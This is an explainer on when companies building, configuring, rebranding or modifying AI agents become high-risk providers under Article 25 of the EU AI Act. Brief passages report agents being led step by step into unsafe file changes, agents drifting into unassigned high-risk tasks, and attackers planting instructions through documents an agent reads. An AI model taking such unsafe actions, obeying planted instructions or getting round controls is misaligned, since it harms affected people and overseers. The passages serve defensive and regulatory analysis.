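# When agent builders become high-risk AI providers under Article 25 of the EU AI Act

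## Who is the provider of an agent before Article 25 applies

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages up to August 2028. Much as EU product-safety law does, the Act places most legal duties on the company that brings a system to market, and those duties increase with the harm the system's use could do. If a company further down the supply chain renames the system, alters it or puts it to a riskier use, Article 25 in some cases moves the duties from the original supplier to that company.

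AI agents make Article 25 harder to apply. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, browsers or databases, with little human input between steps. Often one company trains the underlying model, another sells software for running agents, and a third sets up an agent for a particular job, such as sorting applicants. Anyone applying Article 25 must know who originally held the provider's duties to tell whether it has moved them.

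### Providers, deployers and high-risk uses

The Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* text defines each role by what a company does with a system. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The system may reach the deployer through a distributor, which passes on a system that someone else supplied, or an importer, which is a company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. One company can hold several of these roles.

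The provider of a high-risk system has much heavier obligations than the deployer. Before supplying the system, the provider must build it to the Act's requirements, document it and complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements. The deployer receives a finished system and must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. A provider that mistakes itself for a customer has therefore missed most of the work the Act requires of it.

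A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product (or the product itself) that needs a third-party check under other EU laws, such as those on lifts or toys. Or its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends as shown in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, may appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. For agents the list matters more. Its eight areas, which Germany's network regulator also sets out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* guide, are:

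1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

An agent working in one of these areas falls under Annex III only if its purpose matches a particular use listed there. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent on this basis. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates falls under point 4(a). An accounting agent that reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders and triggers payment is not listed, but it would fall under point 5(b) if it also assessed people's creditworthiness.

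Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act exempts listed systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, such as those with no real effect on the final decision. But under the text of Article 6 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so many agents that handle personal files will not qualify for the exception. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before it supplies the system.

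### Agents, models and systems

The Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies, says none is needed because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover them. An agent will typically contain such a model and will count as an AI system, since it usually has an interface. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software, and in the July 2026 version it still called its thinking on agents "only preliminary". There is little doubt, however, that the definition of an AI system covers agents. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.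 Software that reads an inbox and then books a meeting easily fits that definition.

A general-purpose AI model is a model, for example a large language model, that can do many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* describes such models as building blocks, which become part of an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves two regulated things, the model and the agent, which may have different providers. Nannini and colleagues base their analysis on this separation: the model's provider is responsible for the model under one chapter of the Act, and the agent's provider is responsible for the agent under another if the agent is high-risk.

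The Act also includes a mixed category, the general-purpose AI system, which is a complete system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. Examples include chat assistants for office work and many ready-made agents.

### Was there already an AI system on the market?

Article 25(1), in the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk AI system in three circumstances:

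- **Name:** it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- **Modification:** it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, and the system remains high-risk.
- **Purpose:** it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and is already on the market or in service, including a general-purpose AI system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

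These triggers apply only to an AI system that somebody else has already supplied or put to use, so an agent builder must first ask whether such a system existed.

A company might rent access to a language model through an API, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and receive answers. The company writes the agent's instructions, the code that feeds the results of each step back to the model, the links to email and calendars, and the screen that staff will see. It sells the result as a recruitment agent under its own brand. The model was already on the market, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts supply through an API as placing a model on the market, but there was no AI system on the market until the company developed one and supplied it under its own name. That makes the company a provider under Article 3(3). The Act's term for such a company is "downstream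 provider", meaning the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether its own or someone else's.

The recruitment company has had all the duties of a provider since its first sale, even though it has not rebranded a high-risk system, modified one, or changed the purpose of an existing system. A lawyer who checked only these three Article 25 triggers might overlook the direct route and tell the company that it has no provider duties. The direct route also makes builders of agents that are not high-risk providers, but with far fewer duties.

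A company that builds an agent only for internal use can still be its provider. "Putting into service" includes supply "for own use in the Union", so a bank that codes a credit-scoring agent for its own loan officers is both the agent's provider and its deployer. Internal tools often carry no brand, and Article 3(3) has no separate rule for them. The sensible reading is that a company running its own software does so under its own name, because otherwise leaving off the logo would leave the system without a provider. Hiring a contractor to write the code does not avoid provider status either, because the definition covers a company that "has an AI system developed".

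A company that buys a finished agent is in a different position, because the vendor has already placed the agent on the market, meaning it has made it available in the EU for the first time. The buyer is a deployer if it uses the agent and a distributor if it resells it. Because the buyer has not developed the agent, it can become the provider only under Article 25.

| Case | AI system already on the market? | Starting role | Route to provider duties |
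|---|---|---|---|
| Company codes an agent on a model API and sells it under its own name | No, only a model | Provider | Directly, under Article 3(3) |
| Company codes the same agent and uses it only in-house | No, only a model | Provider and deployer | Directly, under Article 3(3) |
| Company configures an agent on a vendor's platform | Usually yes, the vendor's | Deployer if it uses the agent, distributor if it resells it | Article 25, unless the work amounts to developing a new system |
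| Company buys a finished agent and uses it unchanged | Yes | Deployer | Article 25 only |

### Platforms that supply most of the agent

The agent platform, in the third row of the table, is the difficult case. It is a ready-made agent, or a product for configuring agents, that its vendor sells for many kinds of task. The vendor may supply the model, the planning software, the connectors and the interface, while the customer writes a page of instructions and chooses which databases the agent may open. Article 3 does not define "develop", so it is unclear whether the customer has configured the vendor's system or developed its own.

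Whether a company is a provider under Article 3(3) or Article 25(1)(c) can depend on whether it builds on a model or an existing AI system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a chat-style general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool that accesses it through an API. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr treats this as a case under Article 25(1)(c) because the company has changed the purpose of an existing system. If the API had led to a bare model, the same tool would have made the company a provider directly under Article 3(3).

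The text supports both readings. Article 25(1)(c) expressly mentions general-purpose AI systems, and it would add little if everyone who adapted one for a listed use were already a provider under Article 3(3). That favours Schnurr's reading. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system includes systems meant "for integration in other AI systems", and Article 25(4) deals with suppliers whose AI systems become part of somebody else's high-risk system. Both provisions imply that a builder can create a new AI system by integrating a whole existing one.

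The provider is probably best identified by looking at what the customer has added. A customer who only types instructions into the vendor's settings page is still using the vendor's system, and is therefore a deployer. A separate application with its own interface, logic and connections to company records looks like a new system, even if a vendor's agent does much of the work inside it. Combining several agents also suggests a new system. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat AI systems that feed one decision as a single system. The draft covers risk classification and leaves other rules to determine the provider, but a company that links three bought agents into one hiring tool has still assembled something that none of its vendors supplied.

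For a tool like Schnurr's, the company is the provider of a high-risk system on either reading, so the choice between them mainly affects what help its supplier owes it. The choice matters more when the agent is not high-risk, as when a retailer sets up a customer-service agent on a vendor's platform. The Act requires providers of systems that deal with the public to design them so that people know they are talking to a machine. The retailer has that duty if it has developed a new system, but the vendor keeps it if the retailer has only configured the vendor's system. In that second case, Article 25 cannot shift the duty to the retailer, because all three of its triggers apply only when the resulting system is high-risk. The retailer would do well to settle in its contract who handles the disclosure, though a contract cannot change who is legally the provider. Schnurr reports that in June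 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which may clarify who is responsible.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, published on 24 July) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act and follows the same dates.

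Builders already need to know which role they have under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act's definitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and its transparency rules since 2 August 2026. A company that sells a customer-service agent today therefore has duties as its provider.

Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully supplied at least one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply may keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Any significant design change after the rules apply ends the exemption. The recital does not define what counts as significant, and agent builders often swap models and add tools, so builders planning to rely on the exemption should expect to lose it early.

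## When an open-ended agent is high-risk and who changed its purpose

The purpose trigger in Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the system was not high-risk before and a company's change of purpose made it so. Both points are easy to check for an agent built only to book travel, but harder for an agent platform sold for general office work, because ranking job applicants is also office work. If the vendor's intended purpose already included ranking applicants, a customer who uses the platform for that has not changed its purpose, and the vendor has been the provider of a high-risk system since its first sale.

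### How the vendor's materials set the purpose

The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, which the provider's materials express, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. An agent therefore does not become high-risk merely because its vendor can predict that some customers will ignore the instructions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from this distinction, and paragraph 12 then addresses systems that can serve many purposes.

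Under paragraph 12, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its vendor presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission then treats the vendor's purpose as including those uses, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Evidence of that purpose includes contracts, terms of service, usage policies, instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote them. The vendor has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

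A use that is feasible and foreseeable but outside the instructions sounds like foreseeable misuse, yet in paragraph 12 foreseeability helps to bring a use inside the purpose. The two ideas are consistent if foreseeability helps define the purpose only where the vendor has not addressed a use. When a vendor offers an agent for any task, the foreseeable tasks show what "any" includes. When the vendor has clearly ruled out recruitment, an employer who recruits with the agent anyway is misusing it or changing its purpose. This reading also keeps Article 25(1)(c) relevant to general-purpose systems.

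A vendor could still object that the Commission is reading the Act too broadly. During the negotiations, the member states proposed an Article 4b on general-purpose systems. According to Muller's statement to the German Bundestag, every reference to such a system's intended purpose would have been read under that article as a reference to its possible use. The adopted Act contains no such rule, so the vendor could argue that guidance should not reintroduce it. The argument has some force, but paragraph 12 is narrower than the abandoned article because it does not apply to a vendor that excludes the listed uses. A company that advertises an agent for every office task would also struggle to deny that it had hiring in mind.

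In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status through its own description of the agent, or whether authorities may look at how customers actually use it. They welcome the Commission's draft as clarification, but summarise it as rejecting a bare disclaimer wherever the vendor's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The draft's own wording is more lenient, since a disclaimer fails where the vendor's presentation provides for or promotes such uses. The difference is large for a capable office agent that could feasibly rank applicants, grade exams or assess borrowers, because the Commission's wording still lets its vendor exclude a use that the agent would perform well.

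The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nonetheless expects national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to follow them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. According to a footnote in the classification draft, the separate value-chain guidelines will explain in more detail when each of the three triggers may apply. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that those guidelines were part of the Commission's programme for 2026.

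### Human review and linked agents

A vendor cannot keep a recruitment agent out of the high-risk category by having a person approve its output. In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission explains that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, and so does not affect whether Annex III covers it. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in any case. One of the draft's examples is a matching tool that gives recruiters scores and a list such as the "top 5 candidates". The recruiters may override it, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

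Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification either. Suppose one agent extracts data from CVs, another compares it with the job description and a third drafts invitations for the best matches. Under paragraph 75, the Commission would classify the three as a single system, because their joint output materially influences decisions about individual applicants. The paragraph expressly covers agents that interact through linked actions if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, a component stays outside the high-risk system if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to that purpose. For example, an agent that sends the staff newsletter does not become high-risk because it runs on the same platform as the CV-ranker.

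In *Boiling the Frog*, a study of whether users can lead office agents step by step into unsafe actions, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) warn that paragraph 75 could even make all general-purpose AI models high-risk. That seems wrong, because the high-risk rules apply to systems, not models, and linking agents together matters only when the combination has a high-risk purpose.

### The exemption for minor tasks

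A system whose purpose appears in Annex III can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

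The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In recruitment, its draft would exempt a system that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications, checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register or organises CVs in a searchable database. None of these tasks involves judging which candidate is better.

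Ranking does involve such a judgement. The Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory. Ranking applicants will also usually amount to profiling, which rules out the exemption whatever the task. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability. It includes predicting who would do a job well, but not necessarily simply grouping people by age or height.

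The exemption can help a company that configures somebody else's agent, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only if the system becomes high-risk under Article 6, which contains the exemption. An employer that sets up a general agent solely to schedule interviews should therefore not become its provider. The employer would be wise to record why, using the points the draft asks providers to cover: the system's purpose, the use in Annex III, the condition that applies and the reason the system does not profile anyone. If the employer later asks the same agent to rank the candidates it invites, the exemption no longer applies, because the scheduling has become part of a system that influences the choice.

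Whether a use is high-risk also depends on whom the agent serves. The draft excludes from the high-risk list a system that helps a jobseeker tailor a CV or choose among vacancies, as long as only the jobseeker receives the recommendations. An office agent can therefore advise an applicant about a vacancy without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it advises the employer about the same vacancy.

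### The vendor's choice

On the Commission's reading, the vendor of a general agent has the duties of a high-risk provider unless it excludes the listed uses throughout its materials. If it excludes them, those duties fall on whoever later adopts the agent for a listed use. Otherwise, a customer who uses the agent to rank applicants is only a deployer.

Accepting the duties is difficult for a product meant to do almost anything. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A platform vendor cannot complete that inventory alone if its customers decide which databases and tools to connect. Technical standards are little help so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only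 one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Many vendors therefore have good reason to exclude the listed uses, even if they lose some sales to personnel departments and banks. A vendor could also sell a separate recruitment agent that meets the high-risk requirements and exclude recruitment from its general product, as long as its advertising clearly distinguishes the two.

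A vendor does not pass the provider's duties to its customer by wrongly declaring its agent not to be high-risk. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", but it also requires the customer to have changed the system's purpose, and using an agent for something its vendor already intended is not a change. Under Article 80, market surveillance authorities can review the vendor's classification, require the vendor to comply, and penalise it if it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

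### One office agent in five situations

The table applies this to a general office agent that an employer uses to rank job applicants. In this example, the employer has only configured the vendor's system. If the employer had developed a new system, it would be a provider directly.

| How the vendor sells the agent | What the employer does | Does the vendor's purpose include ranking applicants? | Likely provider of the high-risk system |
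|---|---|---|---|
| For any office task | Ranks applicants | Yes | Vendor |
| With high-risk uses excluded in all materials | Sets it up as a standing CV-ranker | No | Employer |
| With recruitment excluded in the terms but shown in a sales demo | Ranks applicants | Yes | Vendor |
| With high-risk uses excluded in all materials | One employee asks for a ranking once | No | Disputed: employer or nobody |
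| With high-risk uses excluded in all materials | Says only "fill this vacancy", and the agent ranks candidates | No | Employer, if one instruction can change the purpose |

Bisconti and colleagues discuss almost the same example, in which an employee uses a general-purpose agent to prioritise or filter applications, and they place the provider's duties on the agent's vendor. One of their two reasons is that a product sold as a general assistant covers every use its vendor has not consistently forbidden. This reason follows paragraph 12 and settles the case of an agent sold for any office task.

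The paper also argues that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so the employee who starts the ranking does not take over the provider's duties. This reads too much into paragraph 70, which is about whether human review makes a system less risky in law. It does not say that users can never give a system a new purpose, and Article 25(1)(c) covers cases where they do. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for a vendor that said nothing about recruitment, but not for one that consistently excluded it.

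An employer that only deploys an agent sold for any task still faces legal risk. A vendor that believes its agent is not high-risk will not have carried out a conformity assessment or written the instructions for high-risk use that the employer needs to meet its own duties. If a court later rejected paragraph 12, the employer might count as the company that changed the agent's purpose. Before using the agent to rank candidates, the employer should ask the vendor to confirm in writing whether recruitment is an intended use.

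The standing CV-ranker is the clearest case for Article 25(1)(c). The employer writes lasting instructions, connects the agent to its applicant database and tells its recruiters to rely on the results, all against the vendor's stated limits. In a German conference presentation, Horn and Bunz (2025) explain that the provision protects the original provider from liability for a change it cannot control. The deployer takes that provider's place and assumes all its duties. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sold its agent for everything deserves less protection, because it could have ruled out this use and did not.

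In the demo case, the vendor loses its exclusion through its own advertising. A ready-made "CV screener" template in the product would have the same effect. A video by an unconnected consultant should not, because the Act defines intended purpose only by information that the provider supplies. But if the vendor puts the video on its own website, it becomes part of the vendor's sales material.

### Whether a single request changes the purpose

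An employee pastes 30 CVs into the office agent and asks for the best five, although the vendor has excluded recruitment and the employer has never approved it. The Act does not define what it means to modify an intended purpose. However, Article 25(1) names deployers among the companies that can become providers, and a deployer is by definition a company that uses a system, so at least some of what deployers do with a system must be enough to modify its purpose. This counts against a reading one could argue for, that the employee has only misused the product because its purpose depends on the vendor's documents, which use does not change.

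German commentators differ in their approach. Horn and Bunz list using a chatbot to select applicants as an example of high-risk use, without mentioning any technical change to it. The law firm Heuking (2025) writes that the legal status of language models such as ChatGPT depends crucially on the context of use. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Personalwesen* (2025), a guide to AI in personnel work by the industry association Bitkom, puts more weight on the employer's role. It classes employers that only use other suppliers' systems as deployers and treats adapting such a system for the employer's own purposes as a separate case. These approaches are most likely to diverge over a single request, because it involves use without adaptation.

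Whether or not the request changes the agent's purpose, the result is awkward. If it does not, nobody has the duties of a high-risk provider, and the 30 applicants lose the protection those duties would give them. If it does, the employer should have completed a conformity assessment before the employee typed the request, and legislators are unlikely to have wanted a full product-safety procedure for one prompt.

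A change of purpose probably requires the company to decide what the system is for. Written instructions, a shared template or a connection to the applicant database would show such a decision, and so would a regular practice that managers know about and tolerate, but one request against company policy would not. An authority could take a stricter view, so an employer that wants to remain a deployer should forbid such requests, tell its staff and check that they comply. Leaving employees to use their own subscriptions would not avoid the issue, since a German handbook from Datakontext treats the use of a privately bought system at work as professional use. Other laws apply to the single ranking in any case. Nannini and colleagues list the EU data-protection rules on automated decisions among the laws that a recruitment agent can trigger.

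### Tasks that nobody assigned

Agents raise a difficulty that chatbots mostly do not, because an agent can end up performing a task listed as high-risk while working towards a broader goal. For example, if an employer types "fill this vacancy", the agent may write an advertisement, search for candidates, compare their CVs and return a ranked list, although nobody asked for a ranking. Article 25 gives duties to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. Software is none of these, so the agent cannot be the party that changed the purpose under that article.

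The employer's instruction to handle the whole vacancy describes a use listed in Annex III, whichever steps the agent then takes. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection generally, and the European Commission takes recruitment to run from the search for candidates to the conclusion of a contract. The open-ended instruction also makes the Article 6(3) exemption hard to claim, because the exemption depends on the tasks the system is meant to perform and the employer has not limited the agent to minor ones. Whether one such instruction changes the agent's purpose is as uncertain as it is for the employee with 30 CVs, but an employer that fills all its vacancies this way has clearly made the agent a recruitment system.

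The case is harder when the agent's goal does not appear in Annex III. Suppose a manager asks the agent to cover next week's shifts. Under the Commission's draft, allocating work by the availability staff have entered is not a high-risk use, but allocating it by response times or performance ratings is, because point 4(b) covers task allocation based on individual behaviour. The agent might begin with availability and, after a few missed shifts, start to favour people who answer messages quickly. If the vendor sold it for any task, the vendor is the provider under paragraph 12. If the vendor excluded high-risk uses, no person intended the listed use, so Article 25(1)(c) applies to nobody unless the employer is responsible for whatever the agent does under its authority.

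The employer arguably changes the purpose once it knows how the agent allocates shifts and keeps using it that way. The weakness of this test is that it rewards employers for not looking. Employers can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which data the agent may use and enforcing that through access rights rather than written instructions to the agent. When Bisconti and colleagues tested agents running on nine models, the agents made an unsafe change to a workplace file in 44.4% of the risky cases. Bisconti and colleagues recommend placing controls where the agent cannot alter or bypass them. For the shift planner, that would mean giving it access to the staff calendar but not to response times or performance ratings.

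## Putting a name on a high-risk agent or substantially modifying it

A credit-scoring agent is already high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III when a bank buys it. The vendor has completed the conformity assessment, and the bank is a deployer. The bank can become the provider by putting its name on the agent (Article 25(1)(a)) or by substantially modifying it (Article 25(1)(b)).

### Selling or showing the agent under another name

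The clearest case of rebranding is white-label resale, in which a company buys a finished product and sells it under its own brand. A software house that sells the vendor's credit agent to savings banks under its own name becomes the provider, even if it has not changed the code. EU product law has long treated distributors that sell goods under their own name as manufacturers. A software house that instead commissioned the agent and was the first to supply it would be the provider directly under Article 3(3).

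Article 25(1)(a) also applies to deployers, so the bank does not have to resell the agent to be covered. If it keeps the agent for its own use but loan applicants deal with the "Northbank Credit Assistant", the literal wording covers the bank. The bank could argue that the name identifies its lending service, since every bank puts its logo on the pages its customers see. That argument is convincing if the agent works behind an application form and applicants never encounter it as a product, but much less so if the bank has branded the agent itself and removed the vendor's name from staff screens and manuals. Adding "powered by" and the vendor's name would help, but might not be enough, because Article 25(1)(a) can apply even if the original name remains.

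### What a contract can change

In the European Commission's text, the rebranding trigger applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated". The other two triggers and the definition of a provider in Article 3(3) have no such wording. A contract can therefore leave the provider's duties with the vendor when a reseller only changes the name, but not when the reseller substantially modifies the agent or was its provider from the start.

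The proviso's scope is unclear. On a broad reading, an authority must accept the contract and treat the vendor as the provider. On a narrow reading, the contract only settles which company does the work and bears the cost, and the authority can still hold the company named on the product responsible. Article 25(2) favours the broad reading because it ends the initial provider's status when a trigger applies. On the narrow reading, the vendor would therefore stop being the provider despite having promised to keep the duties. An argument for the narrow reading is that authorities and rejected applicants see the name on the product but not the contract.

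Even on the broad reading, the companies can only move duties between themselves by agreement, not cancel them. A reseller that wants to rely on the proviso should have the vendor expressly accept the provider's duties under Article 16. These include putting the provider's name and address on the system, or on its packaging or documents where that is not possible, so the vendor must be identified even if the system carries the reseller's brand.

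### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

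It is difficult to say when a change "affects" compliance. If it does so only when the system stops complying, a new assessment would come only after the system had already broken the rules. If any influence on accuracy or security is enough, almost every update would qualify. Recital 128 favours the wider reading, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not extend it. A workable middle position is that a change affects compliance when the provider's original evidence no longer shows that the system meets a requirement, for example because the accuracy tests describe an agent that the bank no longer runs.

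The Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 notice on EU product rules, has a similar test. As Schnurr summarises it, a modification is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, introduces a hazard or increases the risk, and makes further safeguards necessary. These criteria require added or different risk, whereas Article 3(23) does not distinguish between changes for the better and changes for the worse.

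Schnurr assumes that changing a system's purpose from one listed use to another is substantial, which would cover a bank that starts pricing life insurance with its credit agent. It is less clear whether expanding the purpose within one listed use is also substantial. One example in the paper is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then uses it for every vacancy. A bank that extends an agent from car loans to mortgages faces the same uncertainty.

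Article 43(4), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if the system stays with its current deployer. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. If the vendor made the change, it remains the provider and repeats the assessment. If the bank made the change, the bank becomes the provider of its modified version, and the vendor remains the provider of the versions at other banks. Schnurr adds that the Blue Guide does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect.

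### Changes planned in advance

A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, however large it is. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes during the assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes for all systems, so planning should also exempt ordinary updates and settings. For example, the vendor of a credit agent could plan for banks to set their own loan limits, connect any of five named credit bureaus and choose between two models.

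Only the provider can plan changes in this way, because the definition refers to the provider's own assessment. A bank's change policy has no effect unless the vendor includes it in that assessment. Merely mentioning a change should not be enough either, because Recital 128 requires the provider of a learning system to have assessed the planned changes. An invitation in the manual to "adapt the agent freely" does not show that the adapted agent is still accurate.

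Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A broad assessment requires more testing by the vendor but lets customers adapt the agent without becoming providers. A narrow one costs the vendor less but shifts the work to any customer that wants changes it doesn't cover. Banks would benefit from comparing vendors' lists of planned changes before they buy.

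### Five changes to a credit-scoring agent

Suppose that when the vendor assessed its agent, the agent read a loan application and bank statements, queried a credit bureau and proposed a score with reasons, and a loan officer approved or rejected the proposal. The bank then makes one of five changes.

The bank might start with the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each case. A new prompt that asks for shorter explanations in plainer language probably won't affect compliance, but one that tells the agent to count only half of a freelancer's income could change its error rates for a whole group of applicants. Schnurr raises a similar case, in which a personnel department adjusts scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. These changes may alter the system's risks even though its code and training data stay the same. If the vendor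 provided a field for lending policy and tested the range of entries it accepts, that counts strongly against treating the new prompt as a substantial modification. Without such testing, the bank should rerun the vendor's accuracy and bias tests with the new prompt.

A new tool or data source more often points towards a substantial modification. If the bank connects the agent to customers' card transactions, the agent will base scores on data that the vendor never tested, and spending patterns can reveal health or religion. A tool that reads outside documents also gives attackers a way to plant instructions for the agent. Schnurr considers a retailer that feeds performance reviews and attendance records into its recruitment tool, adds video analysis and uses the tool for internal promotions. Together, these probably amount to a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate them.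 Adding a second credit bureau that supplies the same fields in the same format, or a calculator that only checks the agent's sums, is much less likely to count.

Giving the agent wider permission to act is probably the clearest of the five cases, even though it may take only a changed setting. If the agent starts rejecting small loans without an officer's approval, it loses a safeguard on which the vendor's assessment relied. The agent is high-risk with or without human approval, but human oversight is one of the requirements it must meet. The bank would have a good defence if the vendor had also assessed an automatic mode and the bank kept to the conditions for that mode. Letting the agent send reminders for missing documents without approval should not count as a substantial modification, because sending a reminder does not decide a loan application. The test also does not cover officers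 who approve every proposal without reading it. Oversight then fails just as badly, but the bank has failed in its duties as a deployer rather than changed the system.

Swapping the underlying model undermines most of the vendor's evidence, because the vendor measured accuracy, robustness and bias with the old one. Higher scores on general benchmarks do not replace that evidence, since a generally better model may still treat some borrowers worse. The bank could best argue that the vendor had approved the new model in advance, or had set tests for replacement models that this one passed. If the vendor itself installs a new model, which is another of Schnurr's cases, the bank stays a deployer. The model's developer may also update it behind an unchanged API. The agent's vendor should then remain responsible, because it chose to build on a model that can change. It can reduce the risk by using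 a fixed version of the model.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the bank's past lending decisions. If past officers unfairly refused certain groups, the agent may learn to do the same. Schnurr gives retraining that affects accuracy across subgroups as an example of a change that can affect compliance, but leaves open the case of routine retraining on the latest twelve months of similar data. If the vendor's original assessment set a schedule, data rules and performance limits for retraining, that would count against treating it as a substantial modification. A bank that fine-tunes on its own initiative has no such terms to rely on.

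### Why the compute threshold does not settle the matter

Fine-tuning also raises the separate question of who provides the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training compute grows roughly with the amount of text processed, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, the bank would have to fine-tune on about 5 trillion to reach that threshold, far more than its loan files contain.

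The threshold does not affect Article 25(1)(b). Training on a few thousand past decisions may be enough to change which applicants the agent rejects. The bank would then be the provider of the high-risk system, while the model's developer would remain the provider of the model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains, based on an earlier draft, that a company that integrates a model without modifying it has only the duties for AI systems.

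### Proposals for a clearer threshold

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr still called them forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) only announce later guidelines on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers.

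Schnurr wants the guidelines to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. The criteria would cover new functions that add risk, and significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. The paper sorts possible changes by where they occur: in the model, in the surrounding system, in safeguards such as output filters, or in the organisation, for example in who oversees the agent. Schnurr bases the lists partly on EU guidance on medical-device software, which gives examples of significant and non-significant changes and a decision flowchart. The paper also draws on draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. The criteria in that draft include whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since announced the guidance's publication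 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

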